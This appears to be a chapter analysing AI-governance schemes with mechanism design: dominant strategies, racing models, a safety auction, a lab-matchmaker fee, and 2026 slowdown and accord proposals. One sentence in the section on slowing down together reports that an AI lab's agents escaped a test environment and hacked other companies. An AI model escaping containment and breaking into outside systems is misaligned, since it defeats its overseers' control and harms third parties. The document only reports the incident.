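The same distinction explains why a posted price achieved only 75 percent of the maximum gain in the earlier example of a paid delay, while the best Bayesian scheme achieved 84 percent. A dominant-strategy scheme can also reach 84 percent if a fund covers deficits and keeps surpluses, which balance out on average. The delay goes ahead when its reported value exceeds its reported cost by at least $250 million. The government then pays the developer's reported cost plus $250 million, and the developer receives the government's reported value minus $250 million. If the delay costs $200 million and is worth $900 million, the government pays $450 million, the developer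 receives $650 million and the fund adds $200 million. If it costs $300 million and is worth $600 million, the government pays $550 million, the developer receives $350 million and the fund keeps $200 million.

A regulator with a large reserve and many decisions to make therefore has little reason to settle for Bayesian equilibrium in such settings. If it misjudges the probabilities, its reserve may run out, but developers will still be honest. A treaty body with no reserve can't cover such shortfalls.

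The equivalence generally fails when payoffs aren't linear or when types are correlated, interdependent or have several parts. Gershkov and colleagues show, for example, that when values are interdependent, a Bayesian mechanism can produce a higher expected total value than any dominant-strategy one. Evidence about AI risk is likely to be correlated and interdependent.

### How much to assume about beliefs

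Robert Wilson's complaint about rules that depend on details nobody knows applies to the E's and the bets. In 2005, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris turned it into a formal test of whether honesty remains an equilibrium whatever participants believe about one another. As Hellwig recounts, when values are private, only mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy pass. This is because a developer might be certain that its rivals have some particular set of types, and honesty must then be its best reply to the reports those types would make. Since they could be any types, honesty must be its best reply to every possible set of reports.

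Hellwig thinks this test is too strict for his model because it includes beliefs that everyone in the model knows to be wrong. His weaker test keeps the model's structure fixed and varies only the probabilities, but efficiency and a balanced budget still can't be combined. The regulator therefore can't escape the impossibility result with only some knowledge of beliefs, and needs to know the probabilities themselves.

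A regulator could reasonably rely on assumed probabilities if it had watched hundreds of similar companies make similar decisions. It would have no such record for frontier AI, and the developers might revise their beliefs about each other whenever one released a model.

### Misreporting when honesty is dominant

The strongest evidence against requiring dominance comes from laboratory experiments, where people often misreport even though honesty is their dominant strategy. If people don't recognize that strategy, the regulator has given up efficiency or a balanced budget for a benefit that exists only in theory.

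*Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods* (Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac, 2000) tested the pivot mechanism on groups of five or ten people. Each participant received a positive or negative value for a proposed project and reported a value to the mechanism. According to *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005), only about 10 percent of the reports were honest, and 13 of 20 participants never reported their true value.

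Part of the problem was that participants found the rules confusing. *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports that in a 2001 experiment by Kawagoe and Mori, honest reports rose from 16 to 47 percent when participants also received a table of payoffs. Another part of the problem is that many lies under the pivot mechanism leave the liar no worse off. In the security example, any report above 40 gives A the same result, so A can't learn from experience that 60 is the best one.

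Lying hurts participants more when the decision can vary continuously, like the length of a pause, because every misreport then shifts the outcome a little. In an experiment by Cason and colleagues that Healy describes, about half of the pairs of participants played the dominant strategies under the pivot mechanism, where the decision was not continuous, compared with 81 percent when it was. In Healy's own experiment, which also used a continuous decision, half of the reports were exactly honest, and most of the others did not lower the participant's payoff given what the rest of the group was doing.

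These findings don't favor Bayesian schemes. A person who can't find a strategy that is always best will probably have even more trouble finding one that is best only on average. Healy compared five mechanisms for funding a public good, and the one with a dominant strategy was the most efficient. Under the Walker mechanism, which is efficient if people reach its Nash equilibrium, behavior never stabilized and participants often ended up with less than they started with.

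Homma and colleagues found a more mixed result when they compared the pivot mechanism with voluntary contributions. Two participants decided whether to fund a project that cost 20 and was worth 9 to one and 13 to the other. They adopted the project more often under the pivot mechanism, but were better off overall with voluntary contributions. Even when both participants report their values honestly, the pivot mechanism wastes half of the gain of 2, because the one who values the project at 13 has to pay a tax of 1. But the participants knew each other's values, which rival AI developers don't, and that knowledge makes it much easier to agree on contributions.

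AI companies can also hire economists to explain a mechanism, so they would probably misreport less often than laboratory participants, though they might not trust the mechanism even if they understood it.

### Making the best strategy obvious

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposes a stricter standard that addresses both confusion and distrust. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative, judged from the point where the two first differ. A participant can then see that the strategy is best without working through what everyone else might do.

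Suppose a developer values a training permit at $70 million. If a single permit is sold in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding 70 is dominant but not obviously so. A bid of 80 might win the permit for 50, while a bid of 70 might lose. To see that 70 is better, the developer has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. If the price instead rises on a public clock and developers drop out one by one, the comparison is easier. When the price reaches 40, staying until 70 is obviously better than quitting, because the developer gets nothing if it quits and at worst nothing if it stays.

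Li tested three pairs of mechanisms. The two in each pair should produce the same outcomes, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. In all three pairs, participants played the dominant strategy significantly more often under the obviously strategy-proof mechanism, and the difference remained after they had played each mechanism five times with feedback. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) replicated the experiment in *Obviousness around the clock*. They conclude in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions* that learning depends on what feedback people get and, to a large extent, on how it is presented. A regulator could therefore help developers by running practice rounds and showing them clearly what would have happened if they had reported differently.

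Li also proves that if a designer can commit to each participant only on matters that participant can observe, it can carry out obviously strategy-proof rules and no others. Under the pivot mechanism, A must trust the regulator's claim that B's and C's reports justify a bill of $40 million. With a public clock, a developer can watch the price and leave at any time. This difference matters for an AI treaty because its members may not trust the body that runs it.

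Honesty under the pivot mechanism doesn't meet Li's criterion. If A honestly reports 60, the regulator might reject the standard, while a report of 70 might get it adopted at no charge. A posted price does meet the criterion, because a developer that accepts a favorable price gets either a good deal or nothing, while refusing certainly gets it nothing. But like the delayed release, a posted price misses some worthwhile deals.

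### Restraint without payments

Developers might also hold back without any mechanism if each believes that the others will respond to what it does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models this.

Two firms each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment, and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which might represent progress in alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own progress at a rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β. A firm *races* when it goes at full speed and *paces* when it advances along the threshold.

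If the risk above the threshold is a constant λ per year, joint pacing can be an equilibrium when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

and joint racing can be one when

λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

When risk grows with distance above the threshold, the same conditions hold for an "effective" risk that summarizes the value of a race that starts at the threshold.

Suppose α is 40 percent a year, β is 30 percent, and safety advances at half the maximum speed.

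| Annual risk above the threshold | Joint racing | Joint pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| 5% to 20% | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 20% | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

At low risk, the firms value growth more than safety, and either firm can guarantee itself the payoff from racing, whatever its rival does. At high risk, a firm that is ahead would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival keeps racing. At intermediate risk, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

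To see why, suppose the risk is 10 percent and the firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year. The next table shows the value of a firm's future profits, as a multiple of its current annual profit, when both firms start at the threshold.

| Firm's choice | Rival always paces | Rival paces until the firm races | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 5 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Race | 10 | 4 | 4 |

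Neither racing nor pacing is a dominant strategy, because racing is better against a rival that never changes course, whether cautious or reckless, and pacing is better only against a rival that will respond. A firm that slows down alone achieves little because the faster firm determines the risk for both.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms agree on the risk. If one firm put the risk at 3 percent and the other at 12 percent, the first would prefer to race. The second would prefer joint pacing, but it would do better to race too if its rival always raced.

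Faster progress on safety helps. If the threshold advanced at 80 percent of the maximum speed instead of 50 percent, the two boundaries would fall from 5 and 20 percent to 2 and 8 percent. But when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety progress comes to the maximum speed.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay secret for a fixed time until it deploys them. A firm can then race unnoticed and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a risk of 10 percent, joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is at most 1.8 years. At 6 percent, the limit is about four months. Above 20 percent, joint pacing can be an equilibrium with any delay, but joint racing is then also a Nash equilibrium. The firms may therefore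 gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal models and report what it finds.

The model leaves out much of what developers keep private. In it, both firms know the risk, where the threshold lies and each other's profits, and only recent progress is hidden. Since the firms consider only their own profits, joint pacing can also fail at a level of risk that the public would find unacceptable.

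### What rivals know about each other

Making capabilities public doesn't always reduce risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that each choose once how much to spend on safety. Safety spending reduces a state's performance in the race, but it raises the chance that the technology works safely if the state wins. A state's expected payoff is

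s × P(win) + (1 − η) × s′ × P(lose),

where s is its own level of safety, s′ is its rival's, and η measures how much it minds losing to that rival. A disaster is worth zero to both. The rival's choice enters the formula twice, because it affects both the chance of winning and what happens after a loss. How much a state risks by being careful therefore depends on how capable its rival is and how careful its rival will be.

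They compare three situations:

- If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same level of safety. This is never more dangerous than when each knows its own.
- If each knows only its own capability, more capable states are more careful because they expect to be ahead. The danger comes mainly from weak states that happen to win.
- If both capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less, while close rivals cut safety to get ahead.

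Whether making capabilities public helps depends on how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. If the more capable state always won and η were 0.9, a lead of 0.9 would allow it to be completely safe. The chance of disaster would be 50 percent with a lead of 0.45 and 89 percent with a lead of 0.1. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only if a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65 percent chance of winning.

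The historical examples are suggestive, though other explanations are possible. In 1957, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental missiles. The United States rushed to catch up and by 1961 had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the United States learned from the public launch of Sputnik that it was behind in a close contest, and it sped up its own satellite program.

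Fudenberg and Koh view transparency more favorably because the firms in their model can react. If a firm can see its rival speed up and respond at once, the rival gains less from speeding up. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states make a single choice, so they can use information to judge how close the race is but not to enforce restraint. A regulator using transparency should therefore give developers current information about each other's pace and a way to respond to it. A one-time disclosure that two developers are almost level could make both less careful.

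### How many developers compete

The number of developers affects how each one responds to the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Tan's model of preemption has the same logic.

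A firm's best choice depends on what its rivals do. If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, the others should slow down in response, and all of them can be better off. This gives developers a reason to support rules that bind the whole industry. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, so limiting computing power could make a concentrated industry less safe.

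In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, the danger instead arises as soon as there are two competitors, and additional competitors make the race less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity in equilibrium, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. A regulator would take a considerable risk by relying on either model to decide how many developers to allow. In both models, however, one developer's restraint is worth little unless the others also hold back.

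## Testing published AI schemes against the limits

Researchers have described some AI governance schemes as making a safe or cooperative choice dominant. Companies and governments have proposed others without using the word. A reader can test any of them with five questions:

1. What do developers keep private? For every number in the rule, ask who knows it and who would gain by misstating it.
2. Is the recommended choice best for every type of developer, whatever its rivals do? A single case in which another choice does better disproves dominance.
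3. Who funds the payments, and who keeps any money left over?
4. Who may refuse to take part, and what happens if they do?
5. What does someone check, and can the developer influence the evidence?

It also helps to ask whether the choice that is supposed to be dominant is joining the scheme, reporting honestly or developing AI safely.

### An auction for safer models

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers compete for a reward by making their models safer. Each developer submits its model to a regulator before release. The regulator blocks models that fall below a minimum standard and pairs the others at random. In each pair, the developer of the safer model wins a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. This is an *all-pay auction*, because developers can't recover what they spend on safety, whether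 they win or lose.

Let b be what a developer spends on safety, p the cost of meeting the standard, v the value of releasing the model and w the value of the premium. The developer's payoff is

- −b if it falls short of the standard
- v − b if it meets the standard but its rival's model is safer
- v + w − b if it meets the standard and its model is the safer one.

Without the premium, a developer should spend exactly p if release is worth more than p to it, and otherwise submit nothing. This is a dominant strategy because the best choice doesn't depend on what rivals do. The premium is meant to make developers do more than the minimum.

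In equilibrium, a developer that takes part spends

b = p + wF(w) − ∫₀ʷ F(z) dz,

where F(z) is the probability that a rival values the premium at z or less. Suppose the standard costs $50 million to meet and a rival's value for the premium is equally likely to be anything from zero to $40 million. The formula then simplifies to 50 + w²/80, so a developer that values the premium at $20 million spends $55 million.

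That is its best choice on average if its rival also follows the formula. The table shows what happens if the rival spends a particular amount instead, assuming release is worth $100 million to the developer.

| Rival spends | Result of spending 55 | Best reply | Result of best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65 | Just over 50 | Almost 70 |
| 60 | 45 | Just over 60 | Almost 60 |
| 75 | 45 | 50 | 50 |

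The developer's best reply depends on how much its rival spends, so it has no dominant strategy. But it can rule out spending less than 50, because it would then lose the right to release its model. The ban ensures that developers meet the minimum standard whatever their rivals do, but any safety beyond that depends on what developers expect of each other.

The same is true of the additional developers that the premium attracts. Suppose a developer values release at $48 million and the premium at $20 million. Without the premium, it would stay out. In the auction it spends $55 million and has an even chance of winning, so it expects to gain $3 million. But if it loses, it is $7 million worse off than if it had stayed out, so a developer that expected to lose wouldn't enter.

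Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by 20 percent and participation by 15 percent compared with the minimum standard alone. Both figures come from applying the paper's formulas to assumed distributions of values. Spending 20 percent more on compliance need not make models 20 percent safer. The gain in participation almost disappears when the standard is very cheap or very expensive to meet, because then nearly all developers or almost none take part, with or without the auction.

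The paper also reports 100,000 simulated trials in which one developer spent up to 50% more or less than the formula prescribed while its rival followed the formula. The developer did worse whenever it departed from the formula. This confirms the equilibrium but can't show dominance, because the rival never departed from the formula.

In the model, each developer's values for release and for the premium are private, but everyone knows how those values are distributed. A given level of safety costs every developer the same. Real developers also have private safety costs, which would make a rival's spending harder to predict.

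Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs of faces to support the assumption that safer models cost more. A measure of unfairness fell from 22.6 to 9.4 as the minority group's share of the training data rose from 5 to 50 percent. A regulator would have trouble drawing a similar curve for catastrophic risks, because it can't count catastrophes in a test set. Bornstein and colleagues also assume that the regulator can measure compliance accurately. They leave the testing protocol to future work, but suggest access to the model or its weights, backed by audits and legal action.

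Competition between developers is a further problem, because even meeting the minimum standard may not be a dominant strategy if release is worth less to a developer when its rivals release too. Faster approval is an especially awkward premium because it gives a safe developer a head start on its rivals.

A regulator could make extra safety dominant in the original example by publishing a second, stricter standard and paying every developer that met it. If the stricter standard cost 60 to meet and the reward was worth 20, the developer would meet it whatever its rival did. But the regulator would not know in advance how many developers it would have to pay. Bornstein and colleagues limit the premium to half of the participants to save money, which makes each developer's best choice depend on what its rival does.

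### A tax on cooperation between labs

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) starts from Tan's model, in which developers race to deploy AGI even at an expected loss. A voluntary matchmaker would pair AI labs to share computing power, data and research results. It would charge them a *Pigouvian* fee, one equal to the harm an activity causes others, and spend the money on alignment research. The fee is needed because cooperation makes both labs faster and leaves less time for safety research.

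The chance that deployment is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the number of years of safety research before deployment and λ measures how quickly that research succeeds. If a disaster causes harm D, the labs' values grow at a rate μ and cooperation multiplies those values by k, the fee for a deal is

r = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ.

The first factor is the safety lost by deploying a year earlier, and the last is Kapelko's estimate of how many years earlier the labs will deploy.

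Suppose λ is 0.1, τ is 5 years, D is $1 trillion, μ is 25 percent a year and cooperation raises each lab's value by 5 percent. The fee is then about $24.3 billion. If the two labs are worth $500 billion each, each gains $25 billion from cooperating and keeps about $12.9 billion after paying half of the fee.

Kapelko gives two conditions for joining, ignoring the matchmaker's running costs. The fee has to be lower than the labs' cost of arranging a deal without the matchmaker, and it has to be lower than their joint gain,

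r < (k − 1)(Vᵢ + Vⱼ),

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the labs' values. Substituting the formula for r cancels k − 1 from both sides and leaves

Vᵢ + Vⱼ > 2λe^(−λτ)D/μ.

Whether a deal is worthwhile therefore depends on how large the labs are relative to the possible harm, not on how productive their cooperation is. In the example, the labs must be worth at least $485 billion combined, or $4.85 trillion if a disaster would cause $10 trillion in harm. Kapelko expects large labs to meet this condition easily, but they are less likely to join as the danger grows. A fee that prevents harmful cooperation works as intended, but it raises no money for research, and the labs keep racing separately.

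Two labs that have met through the matchmaker might make their next deal without it. Kapelko's condition for preventing this is

r/2 < m × [(k − 1)V − r/2] × γ/(1 − γ),

where m is the number of deals a lab expects per period, V is the average value of the two labs and γ is the weight a lab gives to the next period relative to the present one. The left side is the fee that a lab saves by going around the matchmaker once. The right side is what it loses if the matchmaker excludes it from all future deals.

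With one deal per period and γ at 0.9, a lab in the example that went around the matchmaker would save $12 billion and lose $116 billion. With γ at 0.4, it would lose only $8.6 billion, so it would go around the matchmaker. A lab that expects the race to end soon has few future deals to lose, so the threat of exclusion is weakest when the race is most dangerous. The condition also assumes that an excluded lab loses all the benefits of cooperation, but two labs that had learned to work together could continue without the matchmaker.

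Kapelko writes that using the matchmaker is "dominant" in a single round and that the threat of exclusion makes honest play "strategically dominant". For the single-round claim, Kapelko compares three options for a lab with a willing partner: a deal through the matchmaker, a direct deal and no deal. The comparison counts the increase in the lab's own value but not what the deal does for its partner.

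In a race, that omission can reverse the result. Suppose one lab is worth $500 billion and the other $100 billion. They meet the condition for joining, and each gains $15 billion before the fee, which raises the leader's value by 3 percent and its rival's by 15 percent. After the fee, the leader has gained $2.9 billion but lost part of its lead, so joining may leave it worse off if the winner takes everything. The claim about honest play depends on detection and on the other labs continuing to use the matchmaker, so it describes an equilibrium of a repeated game. Neither claim is about safe development, because each lab can still deploy whenever it likes.

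Calculating the fee also requires numbers that labs keep private or disagree about. Labs know more than the matchmaker about how much they would gain from cooperation and how long they plan to spend on safety research. If the labs in the example claimed they would wait ten years instead of five, the fee would fall from $24.3 billion to $14.7 billion. Kapelko acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure D or the risk term, and compares the problem to estimating the social cost of carbon. Participants would set the fee by a form of delegated voting, but they also pay it, so they have a reason to vote for a low one.

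The matchmaker then has to verify that the research makes AI safer without making it more capable. Kapelko proves that if leakage into capabilities exceeds a critical level, no number of deals lets safety research catch up before the leading lab is ready to deploy. In a stricter version of the model, adding deals eventually does more harm than good if there is any leakage at all.

### Proposals to slow down together

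The proposals from AI companies and their employees in 2026 are less formal than either scheme. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to Scientific American. The July employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing or pausing development, but did not ask any developer to slow down yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally, in a comment collected in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

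Amodei proposed a three-step plan in a September essay and principles for legislation in a November essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out both. Between the two essays, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

| Proposal | What developers would do | What it depends on |
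|---|---|---|
| Employee statement (July) | Nothing yet | US support for an international effort |
| Embedded evaluators (September) | Give outside evaluators the access that employees have | Nothing in Anthropic's case, since it committed alone |
| Coordination among democracies (September) | Follow common safety standards and limits on pace | Rival companies and their governments |
| Agreement with China (September) | Follow internationally agreed limits | Consent from both governments |
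| White House accord (September) | Accept internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary commitments |
| Legislation (November) | Assess risks, accept tests and evaluators, and obey limits on pace | Lawmakers, though Anthropic has taken first steps voluntarily |

Anthropic has acted on some of these proposals without waiting for its rivals. It committed to admitting evaluators, and Amodei writes that it has taken first steps toward following the November principles. Under the September plan, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to ABC News. Evaluators can report how fast a company is moving, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that kind of information makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. But admitting evaluators doesn't oblige a company to slow down.

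Amodei argues that some safety practices spread through a "Race to the Top", because companies known for them find it easier to recruit. Adopting such a practice may be a dominant strategy if it is cheap. Suppose a practice costs a company $2 million a year. If rivals lack it, adopting it brings in recruits worth $5 million, and if rivals have it, going without loses recruits worth $3 million. The company comes out ahead by adopting it either way. A long delay in releasing a model costs far more, and better recruiting would be unlikely to make up for it. Amodei also considers the commercial pressure toward a race to the bottom very real.

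Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe it could not do so safely. That promise applies whatever its rivals do, as dominance requires, because it depends on the company's own beliefs. But outsiders cannot verify those beliefs, and the company faces no penalty if it changes its mind.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes companies that would all be safer if they slowed down together but would each lose by slowing down alone. This leaves open whether a company would still race if its rivals slowed down. In a true prisoner's dilemma it would, so a joint slowdown would need penalties. If it would rather slow down too, reliable monitoring may be enough. Companies' public statements can't show which is true, because a company that intended to race would also want its rivals to think it would slow down.

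In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reported. This is some evidence that a company will stop by itself after a scare, but a single episode shows little about how long it would hold back while its rivals continued.

The designer must also consider who proposes the limit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to go public, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A common speed limit tends to preserve the leader's position, so a leader may favor one for commercial as well as safety reasons. A regulator should therefore treat each company's preferred limit as a possibly strategic report, even if the company's concern is genuine.

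The White House accord largely leaves companies to regulate themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering making the accord binding. Until it is binding, each company has to weigh what it would give up by keeping its commitments against its reputation and what it expects its rivals to do.

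### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, named antitrust as one of the difficulties, according to thezvi.

One reply is that companies can do a lot without an exemption. ABC News reported that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before addressing safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the industry's request "a ruse".

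Altman's point is convincing for steps that a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators or delaying its own models. It doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on a speed limit. Even if a legal exemption allowed such an agreement, each company could still gain by breaking it unless the agreement included inspections and sufficient penalties.

An exemption could also make other schemes harder to run. Pivot payments fail when developers coordinate their reports, and regular private talks about pace would make coordination easier. If the government set the limit by law, companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement among themselves, and the government could punish violations. The regulator could still ask each company for information separately.

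### Government access before release

The US government already has some power over AI releases. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. The Trump administration then took on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper.

The employees' July statement also mentions work underway to monitor frontier model releases. Whether companies should cooperate with it depends on what happens if they refuse. Suppose the government asks to test every new model before release, and waiting for the tests costs a company $50 million if its rivals also wait but $200 million if they don't. Waiting is dominant only if refusing would cost the company at least $200 million, for example because officials can block the release.

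The company also has to know in advance what will happen if it refuses. If officials decide case by case, it has to guess how they will treat it and whether they will make its rivals wait too, and it may refuse if it expects leniency.

Early access lets government testers look for dangerous skills before the public can use a model, although developers may be able to hide some of these skills. It does less to control how a company uses unreleased models internally. A developer can use a new model to help build the next one without releasing either, and Amodei's proposed speed limits are meant to control this activity.

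### Talks between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China can compel the other, so an agreement has to be attractive to both. Amodei's September essay ranks three possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI systems can develop improved versions of themselves.

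The order makes sense in terms of dominance. A state gains little by letting people use its AI systems to make biological weapons, whatever its rival does, so a ban requires almost nothing it wouldn't do anyway. Testing takes time and may expose secrets. A speed limit requires each state to give up an advantage that is most valuable if the other state complies.

Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage, and compares the idea to Cold War limits on missiles. This is plausible if both states slow down, but if only one does, the gap between them could grow quickly. Inspectors can also count missiles more easily than they can measure how much an AI system is contributing to its successor.

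Sharing warnings requires much less restraint. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A warning can benefit the state that sends it, for example if that state needs help containing a dangerous system. But a state may stay silent if a report would reveal a secret program or a weakness.

Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it pursues coordination with China. The controls put pressure on China without needing its consent. But if they stay in place whatever China does, they give it no additional reason to accept a speed limit. Offering to relax them in return for verified restraint would give China such a reason, but could help a rival that might later withdraw.

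### The schemes compared

The table compares these schemes on the five requirements designers usually want to meet. The row for a minimum standard describes the auction model without its premium.

| Scheme | Dominance | Efficiency | Budget balance | Participation | Affordable penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Yes, if rivals don't affect the value of release | Only with the right standard | No payments | Compulsory for release | The regulator blocks release |
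| Safety auction | No, for safety above the minimum | Not shown | The regulator funds the premiums | Compulsory for release | The regulator blocks release |
| Matchmaker | No | Only with the right fee and no harmful leakage | Fees go to safety research | Voluntary, and less attractive as the danger grows | Exclusion, which is weak near the end of a race |
| White House accord | No | Not addressed | No payments | Voluntary | None that are binding |
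| Government access before release | Yes, if refusing always costs more than cooperating | Only if the tests are worth the delay | No payments needed | Depends on whether access is compulsory | The government could block release |
| Speed limit set by national law | Yes, if penalties exceed every gain from cheating | Only with the right limit | No payments needed | Compulsory for companies under the law | Depends on the law and detection |
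| US-China speed limit | No | Only with the right limit | No payments needed | Either state may refuse | No authority above both states to impose them |
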